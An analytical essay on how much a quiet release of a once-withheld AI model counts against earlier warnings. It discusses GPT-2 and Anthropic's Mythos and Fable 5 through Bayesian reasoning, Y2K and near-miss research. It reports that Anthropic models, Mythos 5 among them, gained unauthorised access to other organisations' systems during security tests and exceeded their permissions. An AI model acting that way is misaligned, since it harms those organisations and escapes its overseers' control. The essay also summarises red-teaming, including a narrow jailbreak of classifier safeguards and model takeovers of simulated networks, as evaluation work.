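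Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack may require dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

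The network was an easier target than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once someone had given it access to their networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

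For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model. It took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that had defeated every earlier model, in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones, from three successes in ten to six, could easily be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI identified the newer checkpoint as the version that Glasswing partners received, so AISI's April results came from a weaker model than the one Anthropic had handed out.

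In the same round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, equalling the April result. Anthropic's forecast that similar capabilities would spread quickly was therefore correct for at least one leading rival. But sceptics also had a good argument for not expecting a cyber catastrophe from Mythos, since none had followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI answered that people had been comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models. On harder tests of exploit-building, the version that partners received was much better. This weakens the sceptics' argument but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic had already been alarmed by what it saw in internal testing. "Catastrophe" is also a high standard, since a moderate rise in successful attacks would do considerable damage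 and be much harder to notice or trace to one model.

### Did Anthropic release the same model in June?

On 9 June, nine weeks after its warning, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Anthropic said in its launch post that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It did not say this of Mythos Preview, and it called Mythos 5 an "upgrade" to that model, comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. Critics who say that Anthropic released the model it had withheld are treating these three products as one.

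On cyberattacks, the gain was modest. Epoch AI lists results from one test of complete attacks, in which Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic was already selling to everyone, in 16.6%.

The claim that Anthropic released "the same model" is literally false, but a critic can easily correct the claim to say that in April Anthropic considered a model of this ability unfit for general release, and in June it sold one that was at least as able. Whether Anthropic changed its mind depends on the safeguards. In April it had said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer "Mythos-class models" to all its users once it could block their most dangerous outputs. The June launch followed that plan, though it came soon after such an urgent warning.

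Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and responses for signs of misuse. Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 when the classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or when they suspect distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. The public therefore had a Mythos-class model for most purposes, but Opus 4.8 answered anyone who openly asked for help with an attack.

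Marcus dismissed these safeguards, but in Anthropic's own tests the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. Nobody in those tests was trying to get round the classifiers, however. The company also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks, and aimed instead to make them so slow and expensive that it would catch attackers before they could use them widely.

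All this is reasonable evidence that the safeguards were serious, though most of it comes from Anthropic and much of it predates the launch.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Three days after the launch, the US government placed both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

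The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a possible jailbreak. It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic had itself warned about AI hacking in April, but that warning is consistent with its objection if the jailbreak really was minor.

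Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8 and two models from other developers, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

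If that is right, this jailbreak added almost no risk beyond what people could already do with existing tools. But this account comes from a company defending its product, and the government did not publish its own. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests.

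The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after about 18 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Researchers had found at least one gap in the safeguards within days of the launch. Neither side's published account suggests that an attacker had used it.

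### Was the release quiet?

The government's order made the release politically eventful, but the April warning should be judged by whether people used the new models to attack others.

Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse that it had detected and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. People had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance, among other things. Only one case, which involved distillation, concerned a Fable or Mythos-class model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarised the pattern as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

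This is useful evidence because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, can see how people use its models. It keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, and it benefits if its safeguards appear to work. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 65 of the days the report covers, because it launched in June and then spent 18 days offline. A skilled group could spend longer than that preparing an attack, and investigators might need longer still to identify which model it had used.

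The distillation case also bears on the April warning, in which Anthropic feared that dangerous capabilities would spread to people who would not control them. Someone who copied Fable 5's abilities into another model could release that model without safeguards. The detected attempt shows that somebody wanted to copy those abilities, though not that anyone succeeded.

SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), a briefing by an accounting and consulting firm, mentions reports in April that someone had gained unauthorised access to the restricted model through an outside vendor. By the end of that month, Anthropic had not named the vendor or said whether any of the model's output had leaked. The briefing is a second-hand source and does not connect the incident to any attack. Still, restricting a model to selected organisations protects the public only if those organisations and their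 suppliers keep it secure.

Another group of incidents did involve real intrusions, but no outside user was behind them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. More disclosures about models exceeding their permissions in tests followed in August. These incidents make it hard to call the summer harmless, but they don't confirm the April warning, which was about people using such models against others. Anthropic had addressed the danger of a model misbehaving by itself separately, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the Glasswing announcement.

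In April, Anthropic warned of a rise in the number and severity of attacks as people gained access to such capabilities. Its misuse report contains no sign that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had contributed to such a rise by the end of August. Whether the repairs made under Project Glasswing helped prevent that is a separate question. Anthropic has never offered the full hacking ability of these models to the general public. On 6 October it opened a larger verification programme, much looser than the April arrangement, that gives security professionals who qualify one of three levels of access, with fewer blocked requests.

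| Claim in April 2026 | Evidence since | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview is better than all but the most skilled people at exploiting flaws | It took over both of AISI's simulated networks, and Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of trend | A large advance confirmed; unproven against well-defended systems |
| It has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities | By 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 in open-source software and knew of 97 repairs; VulnCheck questioned the severity ratings | Partly confirmed |
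| Similar capabilities will soon spread | By May GPT-5.5 had equalled Mythos Preview's April result on one AISI network | Confirmed for a rival developer; not shown for malicious groups |
| Without safeguards, attacks could become much more frequent and destructive | Anthropic reported no attacks using Fable or Mythos-class models among the misuse it stopped up to August | Not observed; the public never had these models without safeguards |
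| Better safeguards could make Mythos-class models safe to release | Amazon researchers found a narrow way round them; Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak by 30 June | Supported so far, mostly by Anthropic's own evidence |

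## How much does a quiet release count against a warning?

A quiet release is some evidence against a warning of harm. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how likely people were to have seen harm by now if the warning was right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, gives the exact relationship.

Let p be the probability, before the release, that the model is dangerous. Let h be the probability that people would see harm within a given period if it is dangerous, and assume for now that they would see none if it is harmless. A quiet period can then come about in two ways. Either the model is dangerous and no harm has shown, which has probability p(1 − h), or the model is harmless, which has probability 1 − p. The revised probability of danger is the first of these divided by their sum:

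P(dangerous, given a quiet release) = p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + 1 − p)

Suppose that p is 0.3.

| Chance of seeing harm if the model is dangerous (h) | Probability of danger after a quiet release |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 |

If 300 of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous and h is 0.1, 270 of the dangerous ones stay quiet, and so do all 700 harmless ones. So 270 of the 970 quiet models are dangerous, or 28%, which is barely below the original 30%. If h is 0.9, only 30 of the 730 quiet models are dangerous, and a critic who calls the warning a false alarm is very probably right.

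Someone who would have cited an attack as proof of the warning must accept that the lack of one counts against it, though not necessarily by as much. If h, the chance that a dangerous model causes visible harm, is 0.1, then visible harm would have raised the probability of danger from 0.3 to 1, while a quiet release lowers it only to 0.28. The large rise had only a 3% chance of happening and the small fall had a 97% chance, so the difference in size doesn't unfairly favour the warning.

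The assumption that no harm follows the release of a harmless model is too strong for cyberattacks, which happen anyway and which people may blame on the wrong model. Suppose that h is 0.5, but that people would blame even a harmless model for some harm 20% of the time. A quiet period then lowers the probability of danger to 0.21 instead of 0.18, because a harmless model would have only an 80% chance of one.

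### What h depends on

The longer people wait, the larger h becomes. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance each month of causing harm that somebody notices, h is 14% after three months, 46% after a year and 84% after three years. If nobody notices any harm, an initial 0.3 probability that the model is dangerous falls to 0.27, 0.19 and 0.06 at those times.

The weight of a quiet release also depends on detection, because a harm counts as an observation only if somebody notices it and traces it to the model. If a dangerous model would cause harm in 60% of cases but investigators would trace only half of those, h is 0.3. Some harms are also rare even when the danger is real. Suppose "dangerous" means that the model has a 2% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. Even with perfect detection, a year without one lowers the probability of danger only from 0.300 to 0.296.

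The same release can therefore refute one fear and barely weaken another. For GPT-2, h is high for a huge propaganda campaign and much lower for small frauds, which OpenAI's monitoring could easily miss. For Anthropic's models, h is still low for most of the harms the company named. Fable 5 had been on sale for about 65 days by the end of August 2026, so at 5% a month, h is about 0.1.

### Warnings that gave a low probability

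Many warnings say only that harm is likely enough to worry about. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that a release will lead to visible harm, and another gives 0%. They therefore give a quiet release chances of 90% and 100%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so after a quiet release, a reader should multiply the odds that the worried forecaster is right by 0.9. A reader who trusted the two equally before the release would now give the worried forecaster a 47% chance of being right and the other 53%.

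If the odds that the worried forecaster is right start out even, ten independent quiet releases, with the same two forecasts each time, multiply them by 0.9 ten times. That leaves the odds at about 0.35, a probability of 26%. If the forecaster had put the chance of harm at 90%, a single quiet release would have cut the probability to 9%.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discusses a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Some commentators had argued that people who feared escalation were wrong, because Russia did not start a world war when America sent Ukraine one new weapon after another. Alexander compares two theories, one in which each new weapon carries a 2% chance of a tactical nuclear strike and one in which it carries none. If a reader starts out thinking the theories are equally likely, three new weapons without a strike lower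 the probability of the first from 50% to 48.5%.

He applies the same reasoning to himself in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he expects that things will probably turn out well and that people will then tease him for having worried. A good outcome would be some evidence against his estimate, since it would multiply the odds for 33% over an estimate of zero by 0.67, but it would not show that 33% was foolish.

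OpenAI and Anthropic gave no probability with their warnings, so readers have supplied their own, and they can disagree about what a quiet release proves even when they agree about what happened. A reader who took "too dangerous to release" to mean that disaster was nearly certain will think the quiet release settled the matter, while one who took it to mean a 5% risk will hardly change their mind.

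### How much can two quiet releases rule out?

A critic might prefer to leave the forecasters out of it and ask what the record shows by itself. Suppose that each release of a once-withheld model has the same chance r of leading to visible harm, and that the releases are independent. The chance that n of them all stay quiet is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − r)^n. Statisticians commonly take as an upper bound the value of r that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would happen less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives:

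r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Quiet releases (n) | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Approximation, 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 2 | 78% | 150% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

The last column is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described for doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r when r is small, so the equation becomes nr = 3. With one or two observations r is not small, and the rule gives probabilities above 100%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure, but only if they had treated more than 30 patients.

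GPT-2 and Mythos count as at most two quiet releases, too few to rule out a harm rate of three in four at this standard. If Mythos doesn't count because its public version has safeguards, the one remaining release rules out only harm rates above 95%.

The 78% bound is the highest harm rate that the record doesn't rule out, and it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate of the likely rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds gives a result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly warns that a bound chosen to be conservative may backfire when someone uses it to make a decision. A developer that took 78% as its estimate would withhold nearly every model.

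The alternative is to start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible harm rate, and revise it after each release. Even a prior meant to reflect no knowledge affects the result. One common choice treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and gives an expected harm rate of 25% after two quiet releases and 8% after ten. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 17% and 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using all the information available, on the principle that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For AI models, this means evidence such as how often GPT-2's text failed to make sense, or how Mythos Preview did on the British government's simulated networks. With only two releases, that evidence affects the answer far more than the releases do.

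AI releases are less like surgical patients than even these modest calculations assume. Patients differ, but they have roughly the same operation, and one patient's recovery seldom affects another's. Counting GPT-2's four sizes as four releases would lower the upper bound from 95% to 53%, even though they were much the same kind of program, available to many of the same potential abusers. If criminals are slow to adopt any new tool, all the releases of one year may stay quiet for that reason, and ten quiet releases may provide little more evidence than one.

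The models also differ in what they can do, so GPT-2's uneventful release is almost no evidence about the risk of releasing a model that can write exploits.

### The argument from past false alarms

Critics rarely base their argument on one release. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that people in the AI industry have warned for years about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control. "None of that has come to pass," he writes. He also cites broken promises by Bill Gates, who said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk, who said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten.

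The promises help Jones's argument more than they might seem to, since they suggest that technology executives overestimate how fast technology will change the world, whether they are boasting or warning. But "none" is too strong, since the intrusions by Anthropic's models during security tests were at least a small loss of control. Jones also ridicules an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. If that risk were spread evenly over the decade, each quiet year would reduce the odds favoring that estimate over an estimate of zero by about 1%.

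A critic can reasonably use the history of false alarms to argue for a low p, the probability that the model is dangerous. Nobody can assess every new danger from scratch, so it is sensible to start from how often similar alarms have proved right. If few have, p should start low and stay low until the developer produces good evidence. The developer's word isn't good evidence if it would have given the same warning about a harmless model. Suppose p is 0.1 before the warning. If the developer warns about 80% of its dangerous models and 10% of its harmless ones, the warning should raise p to 0.47. If it warns about 60% of the harmless ones instead, p should rise only to 0.13. Past false alarms are evidence for the higher rate.

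This explains why commentators who take AI seriously can share some of Marcus's suspicion. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who call Anthropic's statements scare-mongering done for marketing, but also calls Fable very impressive.

The argument is weaker against the decision to withhold a model than against general talk of doom. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold many models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, without first declaring them too dangerous for the public. If they withheld harmless models 60% of the time, there would be far more than two cases. A cynic could reply that a company issues such warnings only when it needs attention. That may be so, but showing it requires evidence of what the company knew and wanted at the time.

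Alexander criticized a cruder version in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He was responding to the argument in a thread that fears about AI are unfounded because people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. He tried to find a sensible principle behind it. He rejected "most technologies don't go wrong" because people also cite past warnings about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. He rejected "the world never ends" because those warnings were about many people dying, not everyone, and some predictions of mass death have come true.

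The coffee story may be meant to remind people of other panics that came to nothing, but Alexander can also list dangers that people took too lightly until the damage was done, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To use past false alarms as evidence, a critic would have to show that they are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible in principle. A single false alarm drawn at random from all past warnings would be a little evidence, but one that the speaker went looking for is almost no evidence, because everyone already knew that at least one existed.

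Alexander noticed that his own side also argues this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had found this argument persuasive but could not say why it was better than the coffee argument.

He is right about coffee, but his demand for a census of all past alarms is too strict. Someone can have good reasons to choose a narrower group, and two warnings by AI developers about their own language models have much more in common with the next such warning than the alarm over coffee does. But two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and a group large enough to give one would include coffee.

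Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, try to find features that separate accurate predictions of doom from inaccurate ones. They think fears about AI may be misplaced, and they give weight to whether a concern comes with solutions people can act on. This method is better than counting, provided that one picks the features before seeing which predictions they favour. Anthropic's warning does rather well on actionable solutions because it gave software companies flaws to repair, while a forecast that AI will kill everyone does less well.

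*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) gives the example of a noise that is almost always just the wind. An expert who says "it's the wind" every time will have an excellent record, but so would a rock with that answer painted on it. Similarly, if one withheld model in twenty is dangerous, a critic who calls every warning hype will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that such a rule is sometimes all anyone needs, as with a guard at a pillow shop that nobody wants to rob. The disagreement is partly about what the guard is protecting, since a rule that misses one burglary in twenty years may be fine for a pillow shop but terrible for a bank.

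### When the next model is more powerful

Alexander compares warnings about successive AI models to warnings about increasing doses of an experimental drug. A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and each time the patient takes the dose and is fine. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

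The doctor can be right to grow more worried as the safe doses mount up. For example, suppose there are ten possible doses, each larger than the last. The doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that all ten are safe, and a 9% chance for each dose that it is the first toxic one. After five safe doses, the chance that all ten are safe has risen from 10% to 18%, so the patient's good health is evidence against the doctor's general fear. But the chance that the next dose is toxic has also risen, from 9% to 16%, because fewer doses remain that could be the first toxic one. If all ten doses prove safe, the doctor was wrong about this range and should admit it.

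Alexander doesn't apply this to everyone who repeats a warning. He imagines a pundit who says before each election that one party will set up a dictatorship. The risk doesn't rise from one election to the next, so she should lose credibility each time she is wrong, slowly if she had said 2% and quickly if she had said 98%. In one of his examples, a reader averages a pundit's 90% with their own tiny estimate and gets 45%. After three uneventful terms, that reader's estimate should fall to 0.09%.

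Warnings about AI resemble the doctor's rather than the pundit's if the risk rises from one model to the next. Models have clearly become better at building exploits, which supports the comparison with the doctor. But harm also depends on the defences, and if software companies repair flaws faster with each generation of models, a more capable model may not be more dangerous. The drug example leaves out this effect of better defences, since the patient's body doesn't improve between doses.

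### How people react to near misses

Psychologists have found that people often draw the wrong lesson when a disaster doesn't happen. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, defined as events where chance played a part in averting failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

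In a second set of studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer but had not necessarily lowered the probability they gave to failure. They considered whether people were reasonably updating by Bayes' rule, since an escape should often lower one's estimate of the risk a little, but concluded that this didn't explain the choices. Someone could likewise agree that a quiet release lowers the probability of danger only from 0.30 to 0.28 and still stop worrying.

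Expertise does not seem to protect people much from complacency after a near miss. In later work by the same researchers with Matthew Cronin, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods or hurricanes after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, then asked when a near miss leads to complacency and when to action. One of their scenarios was an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves.

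Much of this research used hypothetical scenarios, and real behaviour can be more sensible. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, and Fran followed. Dow and Cutter found no sign that the first false alarm had made people ignore the second warning.

A quiet release is a near miss only if the model was dangerous and luck prevented the harm. If the model was harmless, people are right to feel safer afterwards. The experiments can't show that critics of GPT-2's delay were fooled, because the researchers built the danger into their scenarios and nobody has established that GPT-2 was dangerous. The flaw that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5's safeguards is a better candidate for a near miss, since an attacker might have found it first. But if Anthropic is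 right that other models could do the same things, little harm would have come of that.

Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, points out that investigators who look for near misses after an accident almost always find some, while nobody catalogues the near misses that weren't followed by an accident. He asks whether a storage tank that blows up had more near misses than the tanks that didn't. If someone uses a public AI model in a serious attack, people will quickly find old warnings that seem to have predicted it. To learn whether those warnings were any good, they would also have to count the warnings about models that never caused trouble.

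## What if the precautions are the reason nothing happened?

A release can be quiet because the model was harmless, or because the model was dangerous and the precautions worked. The preparedness paradox is that a successful precaution prevents the damage that would have shown it was needed, so the public may conclude that there was never much danger.

Bayes' rule shows how large the problem can be. In the earlier example, a quiet release lowered the probability of danger from 30% to 4% if a dangerous model would cause visible harm 90% of the time. Suppose the developer takes a precaution that prevents nine in ten of those harms. A dangerous model then causes visible harm 9% of the time, and the same quiet release lowers the probability of danger only from 30% to 28%.

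But anyone who took a precaution can argue this way, even if the precaution was useless. The 28% depends on the precaution preventing nine harms in ten, which the quiet release alone can't establish, so the defence needs separate evidence of how well the precaution works. Someone who thinks the precaution is equally likely to prevent nine harms in ten or none should lower the probability of danger to 18%.

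### What changed before the release

A quiet release is the weakest evidence about the original warning when the developer has added safeguards. Anthropic's April warning was about Mythos-class models without safeguards, which the public has never had, whereas a calm summer with Fable 5 is evidence about a product with them. It would count against the original warning only if attackers had often got past the safeguards and still done little damage. OpenAI can't use this defence for GPT-2, because it published the model's weights and anyone could run them unsupervised.

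Repairing software flaws makes less difference, since a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it. In late May, Anthropic knew of repairs for about 6% of the open-source vulnerabilities it had disclosed. Unless that share rose very quickly, most of those flaws were still unrepaired when Fable 5 went on sale, so the repairs can't explain much of why nothing happened.

The effect of warning people is harder to measure. Readers who have heard about machine-written news may be more suspicious of odd articles, and companies that have heard about Mythos may install updates sooner. However, a developer can issue a warning and release the model on the same day. If the warning prevented harm, that supports withholding the model only if people would have ignored a warning that came with a release. They might well have done so with GPT-2 and Mythos, since it was the decision to withhold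 that made the news.

If rivals already offer the same capability, a release has little marginal risk, meaning it adds little to the harm people can already do. The lack of harm after that release is then weak evidence about what an earlier release would have done. But if nobody has done harm with the rivals' tools either, that counts against the claim that the capability is dangerous, because would-be abusers already had access to it. The Decoder suggests that GPT-2's feared harms never appeared "likely in part because alternatives had already become available". The alternatives explain why OpenAI's release made no difference, but not why nobody used them to do the feared harm.

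Within weeks, Mythos had a rival in GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI, the British government's testing institute, took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. But GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so it is a poor guide to what an unrestricted model would do.

### The year 2000 computer bug

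One way to estimate a precaution's effect is to compare the damage with that in a similar case where nobody took the precaution. Both cases must involve the same danger, and the unprotected one must not benefit from the other's precautions. The year 2000 bug, or Y2K, shows how much people can learn from such a comparison and how hard it is to meet those conditions.

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. People feared that payrolls, power supplies and much else would fail on 1 January 2000. Organisations checked and rewrote millions of lines of code and replaced equipment. The Conversation puts the worldwide cost at around US$300 billion, while *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) puts it at up to US$500 billion. The date passed with few problems. In Australia and New Zealand, the most serious computer failure reported in the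 first hour was a bus ticket machine with the wrong date.

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, argues that most of this money was wasted. He compares organisations and countries that spent heavily with others that did much less.

| Case | Preparation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | An estimated A$12 billion | No serious failures |
| Italy | An official body that first met in February 1999; repairs only to critical systems | No serious failures |
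| Small businesses in the United States | Many of the 23 million were not ready, according to surveys | Relatively few reports of failures |

The national estimate of A$12 billion may be too high. Quiggin doubts it because Australia's federal government, which did more systematic work than most organisations, put the cost of its own programme at A$544 million. Even a much smaller sum would be hard to justify if Italy did as well with so little preparation. Before the date, a British task force had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks.

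The official American review, which Quiggin quotes, partly supports him. It said that small firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. The bug was therefore real and common, but many failures were easy to repair. Quiggin concludes that most small businesses had succeeded with "fix on failure", which means repairing things only after they break, and that most larger organisations could have done the same outside a few critical systems.

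Quiggin also thinks that people could have known this in advance. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without more repairs. That is a little too confident, because by the rule of three, a year without failures is compatible with an expected number of up to about three, which would mean up to five or six in 2000. That would still be far from a collapse, unless one failure set off others. But many large organisations had already repaired their systems by 1999, so precautions could also explain why that year was calm.

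Defenders of the repairs deny that Italy went without them. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says the Italian and Spanish governments were less publicly active than the American and British ones, but neither they nor their countries' large companies had ignored the problem. The first countries to act paid more and then helped the others. Small firms also had simpler systems and could write invoices by hand while they fixed a fault.

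The American review likewise suggested that less prepared countries relied less on computers or had used what others learned. Quiggin calls the first explanation absurd for a country like Italy. If the second is true, he asks, why didn't Australia copy Italy and wait? That is a good question for Australia, but not every country could have waited for someone else to do the work.

Twenty years after Quiggin's paper, the argument had changed little. In an anniversary blog post, *Y2K*, he predicted that the issue would never be resolved, and software engineers replied in the comments. One had worked on medical laboratories' computer systems and had found faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. A failure there could have delayed urgent tests and spoiled samples. Quiggin agreed that repairs to such systems were worthwhile, but he objected to the rest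 of the programme. His own organisation was told to check whether its microwave ovens were compliant, although it had no systems that depended critically on dates.

The participants disagree less than their tone suggests, since a precaution can be partly necessary and still cost far too much. Italy also repaired critical systems, so comparing it with Australia can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired them. But the comparison is fairly good evidence that Australia's much larger effort on ordinary systems prevented little serious harm.

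Y2K also shows why the preparedness defence appeals to the people who paid for the precaution. Quiggin points out that managers who ordered full repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while those who waited risked blame and lawsuits. Australia's official 17-page report on its programme did not try to compare costs with benefits.

### The copies of GPT-2

OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 from the public until 5 November 2019, but it could not stop others from replicating the model. In August, Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan published a replication. Cohen had recently finished a master's degree at Brown University, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Connor Leahy also made a replication but decided not to publish it, which made little difference once Cohen and Gokaslan's was available.

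For more than two months, anyone could use a replica of GPT-2 that was outside OpenAI's control. If OpenAI had been stopping spammers and propagandists by withholding its model, some of them should have used the replica. Yet OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. This is only modest evidence that withholding the model wasn't what stopped them, because two months is a short time, criminals may not have heard of the replica, and OpenAI's monitoring could easily have missed small frauds.

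Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that she doubted the staged release was particularly useful because the work was "very easily replicable", though it might set a useful precedent. If she was right, withholding GPT-2 can't have prevented much harm, so it can't explain why so little occurred. OpenAI's defenders could reply that ordinary spammers would have struggled to copy the model because they lacked the skill and money. That is a fair answer for the first six months, but not from August onward, when spammers could download a copy.

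The delay might still have given people time to build defences. MIT Technology Review reported that several researchers outside OpenAI's partnerships had begun working on ways to detect machine-written text. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed this work more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output. Even OpenAI's detector was too inaccurate to filter a large website, so detection is unlikely to be why the feared surge in fake text never happened.

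### Open-weight rivals to Mythos

An open-weight model with hacking ability similar to that of Mythos is the closest thing to a case without the precaution, since users can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how many months these models trail the frontier. AISI gave them 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. During most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

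Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so 4 to 7 months later would be between early August and early November. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, the next open-weight model it planned to test, did not match it. TechInformed reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

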